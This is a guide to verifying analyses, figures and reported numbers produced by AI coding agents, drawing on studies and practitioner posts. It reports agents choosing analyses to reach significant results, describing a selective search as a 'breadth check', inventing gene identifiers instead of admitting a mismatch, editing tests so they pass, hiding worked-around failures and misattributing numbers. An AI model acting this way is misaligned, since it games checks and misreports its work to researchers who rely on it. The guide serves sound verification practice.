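Running the agent again is a weak check because it can repeat the same mistakes. Yesil reports that the same coding errors appeared in independent runs. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern in software bug fixing. On 19 of 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a fix in all five attempts, and every fix was wrong. Wrong fixes of this kind tended to resemble one another.

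A better check is to give a new agent the data and the written methods but not the first agent's code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reproduce published social science results. Exact agreement is unlikely. With only a description of the methods, Alizadeh's agents matched the sign and significance of 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex) of the published coefficients, but reproduced the exact figures at most about 1% of the time. A disagreement is still useful because it points to either a bug or a choice that the methods leave open. But the two agents may agree because they misread the instructions in the same way.

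### Simulating data with a known answer

A researcher can build a test oracle by inventing data with a known right answer. For the evaluation with ten answers per question, a program can draw each question's probability of a correct answer from a beta distribution with parameters 0.6 and 0.4, then generate ten answers that are each correct with that probability. This produces an average accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question.

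The researcher creates 1,000 such datasets and uses the agent's code to test whether accuracy differs from 60%. The true accuracy is 60%, so a sound test should give p < 0.05 in about 5% of the datasets. The figure will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4% because of chance. Code that treats the answers as independent will give p < 0.05 about 40% of the time, because its standard error is less than half the correct size.

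The next step is to plant an effect in simulated data, for example by making a second model 10 points more accurate. Across many simulated datasets, the estimates should average 10 points, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain 10. An average of −10 means the code has swapped the models. An average of 7 might mean a join has mixed up some of the two models' answers. The simulation also shows how often the experiment would detect an effect of that size. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports simulated trials with 2,000 participants and a planted rise in employment of 6.2 percentage points. A test chosen in advance detected the rise in 78.8% of the trials.

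The invented data should go in at the start of the agent's code, so that the test covers the cleaning and the joins, and it should include some missing values and duplicates. Its answers must also depend on each other in the same way as those in the real data. An agent that wrongly treats answers as independent in its analysis may also simulate independent answers, and its faulty standard errors will then pass the test.

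Shuffling the real data avoids that problem. In the refusal experiment, the researcher can randomly swap the "before" and "after" labels for each request, which removes any systematic difference but keeps everything else realistic. If each request has several replies, the researcher has to swap all their labels together, because shuffling individual replies would break the dependence that the test is supposed to include.

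### Choosing the best of many analyses

An analysis can pass all these tests and still mislead because of how the agent chose it. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data from simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let the agents choose the outcome, participants and regression details. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

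The problem was that the agents looked at many results before choosing an analysis, not that their code was wrong. Gunsilius and colleagues took analyses that Luna had chosen in a companion set of trials and ran them on new data with no effect. These analyses gave false positives only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. But the trials measured nine outcomes at two dates, giving 18 results. If these were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%, before the agent tried any subgroups.

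People can search for significant results too, but Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, points out that agents make the search fast and cheap. When Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected their results for the number of tests, the median number of tests they reported was between 312 and 378. None of the four agents gave the corrected p-value as its headline figure, and it appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant finding, so a researcher who reads just the summary would usually miss it.

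These corrections are also unreliable. On data from a famous study of the minimum wage, Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In repeated runs on parts of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the corrected result depended on how many analyses the agent happened to try in each run.

An agent's own account of its choices can also be misleading. In the immigration data, Luna tried six outcomes, called this a "breadth check" in its log, and then reported the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better on the minimum wage data, where it declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks. But it also reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task does not guarantee good behaviour on another.

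Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring the selection by replaying the agent. They draw random parts of the data and run the agent's final code on each. Then they restart the agent from the original prompt and record whether it chooses the same analysis. In the immigration example, Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 replays where the p-value was at least as small as the original, and in 32 of 500 where it was larger. Luna was thus about 2.4 times as likely to choose the analysis when the p-value was that small as it was overall. Multiplying the original p-value of 0.012 by this factor gives about 0.03.

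The method cut Luna's false positive rate in the simulated trials from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 replays per dataset. It takes a lot of computing, and it assumes the agent's code is correct and the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data. It doesn't cover cases where a researcher sees a disappointing result and asks the agent to try something else.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Writing a plan for the analysis before anyone sees the results prevents this kind of selection, if the researcher follows it. It also makes real effects easier to detect. The test chosen in advance found the planted 6.2-point effect in 78.8% of trials, while the replay method found an effect in 49.5%. The plan should name the outcome, the rows to exclude, the unit of analysis, the statistical model and the method for standard errors.

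It should also state which results would count as support for the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the immigration question with a neutral prompt, and Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 10% of runs. When the prompt told it to look for supporting results, that share rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code had mostly left out the rule for deciding whether the estimates supported the hypothesis, and a check of the numbers alone would have found nothing wrong.

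Agents do not always keep to a plan. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many statistical models as its own plans implied, and exceeded the plan in every run. Codex matched its plans on average but varied widely. Human teams ran 1.8 times as many models as they had planned. Extra analyses do no harm if the report labels them as exploratory and bases its verdict on the planned ones. The researcher can check this by comparing the transcript with the plan.

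A stricter safeguard is to have the agent write and debug the whole analysis on data with shuffled labels, without access to the real ones. The researcher then freezes the code and runs it once on the real data. The agent can still make any of the errors described above, but it cannot choose an analysis based on the result.

In exploratory research, the researcher often can't fix a plan in advance because they don't yet know what to look for. The agent can instead search freely in one part of the data and test what it finds on another part that it has never seen. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the agents' predictors kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code when the researchers scored them on a million flights from another year.

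## How can a researcher check figures and reported numbers?

A correct analysis can still end in a wrong figure. In *Claude invented my gene IDs*, bioinformatician Tommy Tang describes asking Claude Code to highlight certain genes on a volcano plot, which shows each gene as a point, with the change in its activity on the horizontal axis and the strength of the statistical evidence on the vertical axis. Tang supplied the genes' ordinary names, but the data used Ensembl identifiers, which consist of "ENSG" followed by 11 digits. Claude Code made up identifiers in the right format instead of reporting that it couldn't match the names to the data, and the script ran without an error.

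Tang caught this error by checking the identifiers against a reference table and by looking on the plot for a positive control, a gene that should have become more active. It was in the wrong place. In *4 tests before you trust vibe-coded results*, Tang (2026) also suggests deliberately giving the code misspelled gene names. The code should stop with an error. If it returns a tidy result instead, it is handling bad names without reporting them.

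### Names on the wrong data

Bars can get the wrong names because plotting code often keeps names and values in separate lists. Suppose the refusal experiment has one bar for each category of harm. The agent types the names in the order of the researcher's instructions (weapons, fraud, cyberattacks), but the software that averages the results sorts the categories alphabetically. The bar labelled "weapons" then shows the refusal rate for cyberattacks. Legend entries can also be swapped if the code names the lines in a different order than it draws them.

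To test for both errors, the researcher can set one category to zero in a copy of the data and redraw the figure. Only the bar or line with that name should change. If nothing changes, the script isn't reading the data. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) reports that some models, especially Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, wrote values directly into their charting code.

Two figures can also use the same label for different things. Tang's *I almost sent wrong figures to my collaborators* describes two heatmaps by Claude Code that sorted genes into numbered clusters. Cluster 2 showed more active genes in one heatmap but less accessible DNA in the other, although more active genes usually have more accessible DNA. A default setting had reordered the clusters, so "cluster 2" referred to different genes in each heatmap. Claude found the cause within minutes once Tang described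 the contradiction. Calculating the clusters once and using the same assignments in both heatmaps would be safer.

### Misleading axes, error bars and averages

A researcher can catch many errors by reading three values off the finished figure and checking them against the data. The values should differ clearly and come from more than one line or group, because a swap between two nearly equal bars is easy to miss.

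A researcher should also check where each axis starts and ends. Bars should start at zero because readers compare their lengths. If the refusal chart started at 35%, the bars for 40% and 85% would be 5 and 50 units high, so a rate that roughly doubled would look ten times as large. A line chart can start elsewhere. The axis should also extend past the largest value in the data. According to *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), typical faults in charts made by models include axis limits that cut off the highest points and legend entries for series missing from the plot.

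A logarithmic scale makes large differences look small. If the axis starts at 1, a bar for 1,000 is only one and a half times as high as a bar for 100. A researcher can recognize the scale from tick labels of 1, 10 and 100. But if the code takes logarithms of the data and keeps the old axis title, the labels look like those of a linear scale, and the researcher has to check a bar against the original data to learn that 2 stands for 100.

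A researcher can catch a wrong unit by reading the line of code that recorded the value, or by plotting a case whose value they already know, such as a step they timed themselves. Looking up the plotted values in the data file won't reveal the error, because 290 in the file will match 290 in the figure whether the axis is labeled "seconds" or "milliseconds".

Error bars are hard to interpret unless the caption states what they show. If the refusal rates of five training runs have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the bars extend 4 points each way when they show the standard deviation, 1.8 when they show the standard error, and 5.0 when they show a 95% confidence interval. A researcher can recalculate one bar by hand to find out which kind the code drew.

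Averages can hide missing runs. If a model refuses 85% of requests in each of four runs but only 20% in a fifth, the mean is 72%, but a script that drops the fifth run will report 85%. The figure's script should print the number of runs behind each point, so that the researcher can compare it with the number launched. Smoothing can hide problems within a run. If the loss jumps from 2 to 12 for one step, a moving average over 100 steps rises by only 0.1, so it helps to draw the raw curve faintly behind the smoothed one.

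Published figures contain errors like these too. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared figures in biology preprints with the data their authors had released, and found eight that appeared to disagree. One bar stopped at about 7.7 although the data gave 8.28. In another figure, the labels on the survival curves did not seem to match the data. This count is a poor guide to how common such errors are, because an earlier step discarded cases where the figure and the data differed greatly.

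### How well models draw and read charts

Code written by AI models often runs but produces a flawed chart. In *Text2Vis* (2025), GPT-4o's code ran in 87% of cases, but only 24% of its results passed the full evaluation. In *DEEPCHART*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave models the correct data and asked only for the chart. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on a list of yes-or-no checks when it used Python and 57% when it used HTML. Models that were free to choose picked Python 99.4% of the time. An AI judge scored the results, and the checks covered presentation as well as data, so the *DEEPCHART* scores are not the share of charts with correct values.

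A chart can also look good when the values it plots are wrong. In a harder DEEPCHART test, models had to find the numbers in long business reports. Gemini 3 Pro produced a chart 98% of the time and passed 74% of the visual checks, but it scored only 0.45 out of 1 for calculating the right values to plot. The task is easier for most experiments because their results are saved in a file, and newer models may do better.

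Models read charts fairly well, but not precisely. Zhang, Li and their colleagues asked 16 models 1,119 questions about values in real figures. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the correct value on 87.5% of questions and within 2% on 73.8%. For a bar at 85%, any answer from about 81% to 89% is within 5%. Models had trouble with logarithmic axes and tended to report the nearest tick label. When a bar reached 4.99 on an axis labelled only up to 4, eight of the 16 models answered 4. The researchers preferred clear, uncrowded figures for the test, so accuracy on messier ones is probably lower.

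Agents do better with data tables than with figures. Claude Code answered 90.0% of 500 questions correctly from the papers' text and figures, and 97.4% when it had the data tables instead of the figures. A plotting script should therefore save a table of the values it draws. The table can be right while the figure has the wrong labels, so someone still needs to compare the two. Plotting libraries such as Matplotlib can return the heights and labels of the bars they drew, so a program can check them against the table without estimating values from an image.

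### How reported numbers drift from the results

Numbers in a write-up can go out of date without anyone editing them. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the script for step 2 of a project without alerting the researcher. Step 8 depends on that script's output, but nobody reruns step 8. Barnes recommends monitoring when scripts write their output files, because a result older than the code or data behind it may be stale. File times can be unreliable after someone copies a project to another computer, so deleting the outputs and rerunning everything from the raw data is a stronger check. If retraining is impractical, the rerun can start from the model's saved replies.

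Numbers that an agent types into the text don't update when the results change. If the researcher fixes the scorer and the refusal rate falls from 85% to 81%, the chart may change while the abstract still has the old number.

Percentages bring two more errors. The first is confusing percentage points with percent. A rise from 40% to 85% is 45 percentage points, or a relative increase of 112.5%. If an agent writes "refusals rose by 45%", that would mean a rise from 40% to only 58%. A researcher can catch this by recalculating the change from its two endpoints. The second error is using different denominators in the code and the text. The code may leave out 30 failed requests and calculate a refusal rate of 88.2%, while the text gives this as a share of all 200 requests. Writing "150 of 170" beside the percentage shows which denominator the code used.

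### Tracing a number to its source

A number can appear in the output files and still be reported as the wrong quantity. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked 211 reported results from 18 submissions to a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems. It found 53 results that the agents' files did not properly support. For 47 of them, the value was in the files but belonged to something else. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run's result as an average over three runs.

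After adjusting for how they chose their small sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. A check that only searched the agent's files for each value would have accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because those files contain so many values that chance matches are common.

To trace the 85% in the refusal experiment, the researcher works backwards:

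1. Find the value in a results file, and confirm from its label that it is the refusal rate of the trained model on the test requests.
2. Find the line of code that wrote the value, and check which replies it counted.
3. Find the run that executed that line. Its log should give the settings, the random seed and the version of the code.
4. Run the calculation again on the saved replies and see whether it gives 85%.

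A program can do part of the checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files, then tests whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly sourced. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others were traceable too. A number it doesn't certify may well be correct, but a person needs to check it. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers from the same evidence, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

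Having code insert the numbers prevents typing errors. The analysis script saves each result under a descriptive name, such as `trained_model_refusal_rate`, and the document refers to that name. In LaTeX, which many researchers use to write papers, macros do this. To test the link, the researcher can temporarily change the saved value and check that it changes everywhere in the text. The name can still refer to a result from the wrong run, though, and the surrounding words don't update. An abstract could claim that refusals "more than doubled" even after a correction lowers the new rate to less than twice the old one.

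### Checks that need only the printed numbers

A researcher can find some errors without the code or data. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check for averages of whole numbers. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the total is also a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A reported mean of 3.47 is therefore impossible, since the nearest possible means are 3.44 (a total of 86) and 3.48 (a total of 87).

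The same arithmetic works on percentages and can reveal a changed denominator. If a paper reports that a model refused 88.2% of 200 requests, that would be 176.4 refusals, which is impossible. The nearest possible rates are 88.0% and 88.5%. If the researcher then learns that 30 requests failed and were left out, the reported rate makes sense, because 150 refusals out of the remaining 170 requests is 88.2%.

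Brown and Heathers found at least one apparently impossible mean in 36 of the 71 psychology articles they could test. They obtained the data for nine of these articles and confirmed an error in every one. However, GRIM can't show which number is wrong, and many wrong means pass. A quarter of all two-decimal endings are possible with 25 ratings, and all of them are possible with 100, where a mean of 3.47 requires a total of 347.

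GRIM can also raise false alarms, according to *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026). The test doesn't apply to measurements that can take fractional values, and it needs a different denominator when each person's score is itself an average. If each of the 25 people's scores is the average of three ratings, the denominator is 75, and a mean of 3.47 is possible because 260/75 rounds to 3.47.

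The free program statcheck recalculates p-values in psychology papers. It looks for results in a standard format, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .36", where 2.20 is the test statistic and 28 is the degrees of freedom, a number that usually depends on the sample size. Together they determine the p-value, which should be about .036 here, so someone has probably misplaced the decimal point. The program gives a stronger warning when an error moves a result across the .05 significance threshold, as this one does. It also allows for rounding in the reported test statistic.

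Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers containing these p-values had at least one that was inconsistent, and one in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed the conclusion. These errors are therefore common even in analyses done without AI agents. Some of the flags were false alarms, because statcheck doesn't account for p-values that researchers have corrected for multiple tests.

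Statcheck's developers estimate that it detects about 60% of the significance tests in typical psychology journals. It usually can't read tables, where machine learning papers put most of their results, and it misses results written with a semicolon in place of a comma. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, gave it 52 invented results, each labelled with a different letter, and it misread 43 of them as chi-squared tests. Böschen has developed a competing tool, but readers can easily check the examples.

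A researcher can do a similar calculation by hand for results that statcheck can't read. In a large sample, a difference of 5 points with a standard error of 2.5 gives a test statistic of 2 and a p-value of about .046. This check catches copying errors but not errors in the analysis. If an agent's script drops half the data by mistake, the difference, the standard error and the p-value may all be wrong but still consistent.

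## How do researchers check AI-written code now, and what would a sound routine be?

Most researchers who use AI to write code check it by running it. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who program to describe one recent task they had given an AI tool and how they decided the output was acceptable. The survey ran in July and August 2025, and 527 people answered this part. Nearly all worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and student research assistants were the largest group. The percentages below leave out 21 accounts that were too vague to classify.

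The most common task was handling data, such as joining or reshaping tables (23.9%), followed by plotting (19.8%), debugging (17.4%), mathematical or scientific computing (11.7%) and statistical analysis (10.9%). Many people described more than one way of checking the result.

| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
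| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Worked out some of the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a different AI | 0.4% |

Running the code was the only check in 31 of the 88 debugging accounts and 26 of the 121 data-handling accounts. It can't reveal a silent error unless someone examines the output.

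These figures probably understate how much people check. More than a quarter of the respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly use unit tests (small automated tests of individual functions), ten times the share who mentioned automated tests here. The right amount of checking depends on the task, so O'Brien and colleagues don't conclude that researchers check too little. A glance at a plot is enough if the AI only changed the plot's colours, but a table can look normal even when the join that produced it is faulty.

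The respondents also rated their confidence in their ability to judge the AI's output. This confidence had almost no correlation with the number of checks they described (0.05), and none of the five most common checks was clearly associated with higher confidence. Confidence was more strongly correlated with trust in the tool (0.33) and with respondents' confidence that they could do the task alone (0.30). Short written answers are a crude measure of checking, so the survey may have missed a real link. Some people may also trust the tool instead of checking its output. Either way, a colleague's confidence in a piece of code is poor evidence of how well they checked it.

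Most of these researchers were not using agents. ChatGPT was the main tool for 61.7% of them, and only seven people named Claude Code. An agent usually runs its code and fixes the crashes before the researcher gets it, so a successful run is now even weaker evidence that the code is correct than it was in 2025.

In Nautilus' *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026), astrophysicist Paul Sutter describes spending weeks with coding agents on a new version of VIDE, a program that finds the large empty regions between galaxies. The agents rewrote the core of the program, drew the plots and drafted the commentary. The new version was ten times faster, and Sutter had no doubts about it when he presented it to his collaborators in February 2026. Ten minutes in, one of them asked how it handled the edges of a galaxy survey. Sutter answered easily, but when the collaborator asked again, Sutter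 saw that the method was wrong, along with every result that depended on it.

Sutter doesn't say what the mistake was, but thinks a couple of hours of disciplined checking would have caught it. The collaborator seems to have noticed it from the presentation alone, so asking someone who knows the subject can be a powerful check even if they never open the code. However, only 2% of the survey accounts mention asking anyone.

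### Reviewing a finished experiment in order

Expert readers miss many errors without a checklist. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal asked 607 peer reviewers to read three published trial reports with nine major errors planted in them. The reviewers found 2.6 errors on average.

A checklist may help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a trial report took a short online course and then used a tool that led them through nine points. On average they judged 6.39 of the nine correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process. This is some evidence that a fixed list can make up for a lack of experience, although the usual reviewers may not have been looking for those nine points, and the points concerned missing information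 in medical papers rather than bugs in code.

When an agent has finished the refusal experiment with its 200 test requests, a careful researcher starts the review by writing down a prediction before opening the chart. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez) advises alignment researchers to ask what result they expect before they start an experiment. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends working out the expected outputs, and what success would look like, before asking an AI for code.

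In the note, the researcher might predict that the original model will refuse 30–50% of harmful requests, and that the trained model will refuse 60–80% of harmful requests and no more than 5% of harmless ones. If the trained model then refuses 85% of harmful requests, the result is outside the predicted range, so the researcher has a reason to look for a bug even though the result is welcome. Without the note, they might think they had expected 85% all along.

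It also helps to predict routine quantities, such as a run's cost and speed. A comment under Hughes and Perez's post suggests guessing both and comparing the guesses with the first few minutes of the run. For example, 400 replies of about 150 tokens each should come to about 60,000 tokens. If the bill shows 6,000, most of the replies are missing, cut short or reused from an earlier run. None of these researchers has tested whether written predictions help people find bugs. The closest evidence is Ferman and Finamor's experiment, which weakly suggests that people look harder at results that surprise them.

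The second step is to read perhaps 20 raw training examples, in the form the model received them, and 20 replies from each model beside their marks. The researcher should pick them at random. According to the same comment, some popular datasets, such as Alpaca, are not shuffled, so the first 20 rows may all be of one kind.

After the examples, the researcher reads the transcript. The most useful parts are those where a command failed, because the agent may have worked around the failure without mentioning it in its summary. Edits to tests also deserve attention. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that agents often change a test so that it passes, or write "paper tests", which use invented data or dummy functions and never run the real code. There is some evidence that this reading helps, since Luo and colleagues' AI reviewer caught far more faulty projects when it had the logs and code than when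 it had only the paper.

The researcher's own messages are also part of the transcript. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs in computational biology* (Auslander, 2026, PLOS Computational Biology) would prohibit, for example, asking a model to remove outliers to make a trend clearer. Even an innocent request to rescale an axis or combine some samples can push the result toward what the researcher hopes to find. If the transcript shows five rounds of "try again" before a result of 85%, the researcher should treat that figure as the best of six attempts.

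The third step is to check the headline number a second way. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the conversation between researcher and AI, such as asking the same AI to explain its code, from checks that bring in independent evidence, such as a hand calculation. For the refusal experiment, the researcher can count the saved marks in a spreadsheet and see whether 170 of the 200 are marked as refusals. This tests the averaging but not the scorer, because both calculations use the scorer's marks.

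The researcher can also test the scorer by marking 50 of the 200 replies by hand. If 42 are refusals, the estimate is 84%, plus or minus about nine points, so the total alone isn't precise enough to show that the scorer's rate is five points too high. Comparing the two sets of marks reply by reply is much more sensitive. Even three disagreements, all in the same direction, would be worth investigating.

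More complicated results may need a second program. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* recommends asking the agent for a single-file reproduction, a script that produces the headline result and is short enough for a person to read from top to bottom. The post's author runs it to see whether the main effect has the same direction. A stricter check would run the script on the saved replies and require exactly 85%. The script shouldn't import functions from the original project, because it would repeat any mistakes in them. As with a statistical analysis, it is safer to have a new agent write it from the specification alone.

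*Writing scientific code using agents* describes a similar method for data pipelines, which is to write a very readable version that handles a small part of the data, check it carefully, and then make sure the full pipeline gives the same answer on that part.

The fourth step is to read the lines that define the data, the loss mask, the scorer and the aggregate. In a project of 1,500 lines, these may come to fewer than 100. The agent can list these lines, but the researcher should check the list by tracing the number in the chart back through the code, in case the project contains two scorers and the agent names the unused one. For each part, the researcher writes one sentence on what the code does, such as "the average leaves out empty replies", and compares it with the specification. An agent can also translate mathematical code back into equations, which *Writing scientific code using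 agents* recommends because errors may be easier to spot in that form.

Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining code to read. Auslander wants them to verify every line, treat the code as if it came from an anonymous contributor, and use AI only for problems they could have solved without it. Barnes has built software for supervising agents on the assumption that researchers will validate results by looking only at plots and data files. The four parts above are a reasonable minimum to read, because an error in any of them changes what the 85% means.

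The fifth step is to run the controls through the whole program. One positive and one negative control run this way are more informative than several that test only the scorer. In the refusal experiment, a model known to refuse nearly everything should score close to 100%, and a fake model that answers every request should score 0%.

Next, the researcher changes one thing that should alter the result. If the evaluation loads the original model instead of the trained one, the second bar should fall from 85% to about 40%. If it stays at 85%, the script is reading old results or ignoring the model setting. Reversing the scorer's marks should turn 85% into 15%.

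Researchers can use the same idea to check the agent's tests. Barnes recommends mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking the code, such as by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and checking that at least one test fails. Agents can propose these changes, and Barnes cites a 2026 analysis in which language models produced more realistic ones than older tools did. A test that still passes isn't always at fault, because some changes make no difference. For example, replacing "more than 0.5" with "at least 0.5" has no effect if no score is exactly 0.5. The researcher should make the changes in a separate copy of the project so that none of them ends up in the real experiment.

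The last step is to record what nobody checked. A note for the refusal experiment could read: "Marked 50 replies by hand, recounted the total, read the mask and scorer, ran two controls. Did not look for near-duplicates between training and test requests. Did only one training run." If the result later fails to hold on new requests, a colleague will know to look for duplicates first. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that programming tools could list unchecked items, so that people don't mistake confidence for evidence. The list also helps in exploratory work, where a researcher may reasonably put off some checks until other results depend on the finding.

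### Habits that make a review possible

A review takes much longer if the agent has changed 40 files at once. Hughes and Perez recommend splitting work into small pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they join the shared code), because they find that people are less likely to check a large one thoroughly. In their projects, code review of the core functions has uncovered many bugs, any of which could have meant repeating days or weeks of experiments. Bridgeford and colleagues advise giving the agent one specific goal at a time, instead of asking it to "improve my codebase", and running the tests after each change. They also suggest saving a version before any large change so it is easy to undo.

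Hughes and Perez ask for less care in quick trials, which rarely need code review. Perez spends about three-quarters of his working time on such trials, using notebooks, documents that mix code with its results and let the user run each piece separately. But running the pieces out of order easily causes bugs, and Hughes and Perez say that moving a promising experiment into ordinary scripts often reveals mistakes.

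Write-ups can be small too. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* recommends that each write-up cover one main result and present the result first, then enough detail to understand the experiment, then the interpretation. With this format, the reader has one claim to check and can see where the evidence ends and the agent's explanation begins.

It also helps to have the code stop when something is wrong. *Writing scientific code using agents* includes instructions that forbid an agent to substitute a default for anything missing. It recommends having the pipeline check on every run that the processed data matches facts in the original documentation, such as the number of records. A comment under Hughes and Perez's post suggests giving each slow step its own script, so the researcher can inspect the training data before training starts.

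The same script with the same settings should give the same output. Otherwise, a researcher who changes one thing can't tell whether that change caused a difference in the output. Exact repetition isn't always possible, because models used over the internet can give different replies to the same prompt even with randomness turned off. Hughes and Perez still expect everything else to match, including the settings and the split between training and test data.

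Small coding choices can mix training and test data. The same comment warns that Python's built-in hash function, which turns text into a number, can give a different number for the same text on each run. Suppose an agent uses it to reserve 20% of the examples for testing, and the training and evaluation scripts each calculate the split separately. The scripts will choose different test sets, and about 80% of the evaluation examples will also have been in the training data. Calculating the split in two separate runs and comparing the test sets would reveal the problem.

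Saving model replies lets an interrupted run continue where it stopped, but if the code looks up saved replies by prompt alone, it will return the original model's replies when it evaluates the trained model. The two models' results will then be identical. To prevent this, the saved file has to identify the model as well as the prompt.

Each result also needs a record of how it was produced. Hughes and Perez keep every experiment in a dated folder with numbered scripts. They save an identifier for the exact code version, and each input and output with its settings. Barnes adds a "supervision log", a timestamped list of every file change made by a person or an agent. The agent's transcript alone would not explain a value that the researcher had edited by hand.

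Barnes combines these practices in a scale called the PROOF Ladder, on which each level includes the ones before it.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Version control, and tests that ideally cover at least 95% of the code |
| 2. Published | Public data and a statement of how the researchers used AI |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions for repeating the result, which the original researchers have followed themselves |
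| 4. Traceable | The raw data, the history of every file, the prompts and the supervision log |
| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis made with a different agent, which agrees within limits published in advance |
| 6. Attested | Public confirmation from independent researchers that they have regenerated the result too |

Barnes is clear that a high level doesn't mean a result is right. A scorer that counts empty replies as refusals would give the same 85% on every run and could reach level 3. Level 5 is more likely to expose the error, although two agents can make the same mistake. Barnes describes the scale as a proposal and has not tested whether projects at higher levels contain fewer errors.

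The other habits are also based mostly on the experience of the people who recommend them. The main exception is keeping logs and code, which Luo and colleagues' results support. Small changes and single-file reproductions may well help as much, but the researchers who recommend them offer no measurements.

### Practising on planted errors

Researchers rarely find out which errors they missed, so ordinary work is a slow way to learn to review code. Planted errors give immediate feedback. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried this with 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the system asked the same model for five versions, each with a realistic bug. It then gave the student the first version that still ran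 but failed a test. If the original code had failed, the student received it unchanged. The teachers had warned the students to expect mistakes, but the students didn't know which bugs were deliberate.

Over 2,636 sessions, the students more often edited the code directly when the bug was planted, and more often rewrote their instructions when the model had failed by itself. Their next attempt was more likely to succeed after a planted bug, but this may only be because planted bugs were easier to fix, since each was a small change to working code. In written reflections, the students said the exercise was useful practice in reading and debugging code and made them more careful.

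Pădurean and colleagues measured how students responded to the bugs but did not measure whether they later became better at finding new ones. The system also showed students which test had failed, so they knew there was a bug, whereas in research code the hard part is often noticing one. The paper mentions two earlier tools for debugging practice: BugSpotter, which generates faulty programs, and HypoCompass, which has learners propose and test explanations for a bug.

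Evidence from peer review gives reason to be cautious about training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials of workshops, self-study, mentoring and feedback from editors, with 616 reviewers in total. It found no overall effect on the quality of reviews, but results varied between trials and the estimate was imprecise, so a useful benefit can't be ruled out. General training in reviewing also differs from repeated practice with known answers.

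A researcher could practise on research code by taking an experiment whose correct result they trust and asking a colleague or an agent to plant one silent error, such as a loss mask that includes the prompt or an average that counts failed requests. The code should still run and pass its own tests. Some exercises should contain no planted error, because a reader who knows there is one will search harder than usual and may report harmless code as faulty. After an hour, the researcher compares their findings with the answer and notes at which step of the review they should have caught the error.

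Beginners can also learn by watching experienced researchers check a result. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training should spell out these informal checks, including what an experienced scientist looks for in the output and which plots they draw to understand code they didn't write. In the exercise, an experienced colleague could review the same code aloud.

Measuring progress takes many exercises, because a researcher who finds seven of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A running tally by type of error is more useful at first, since a researcher who misses the same kind of error three times knows what to practise next.

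## Do people find more errors with an AI's help, or fewer?

A researcher reviewing an agent's code can ask another AI model for help. In the largest experiment on this kind of help, AI did not improve people's checking, and those who used it found fewer of the serious errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science study. Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, data or code themselves.

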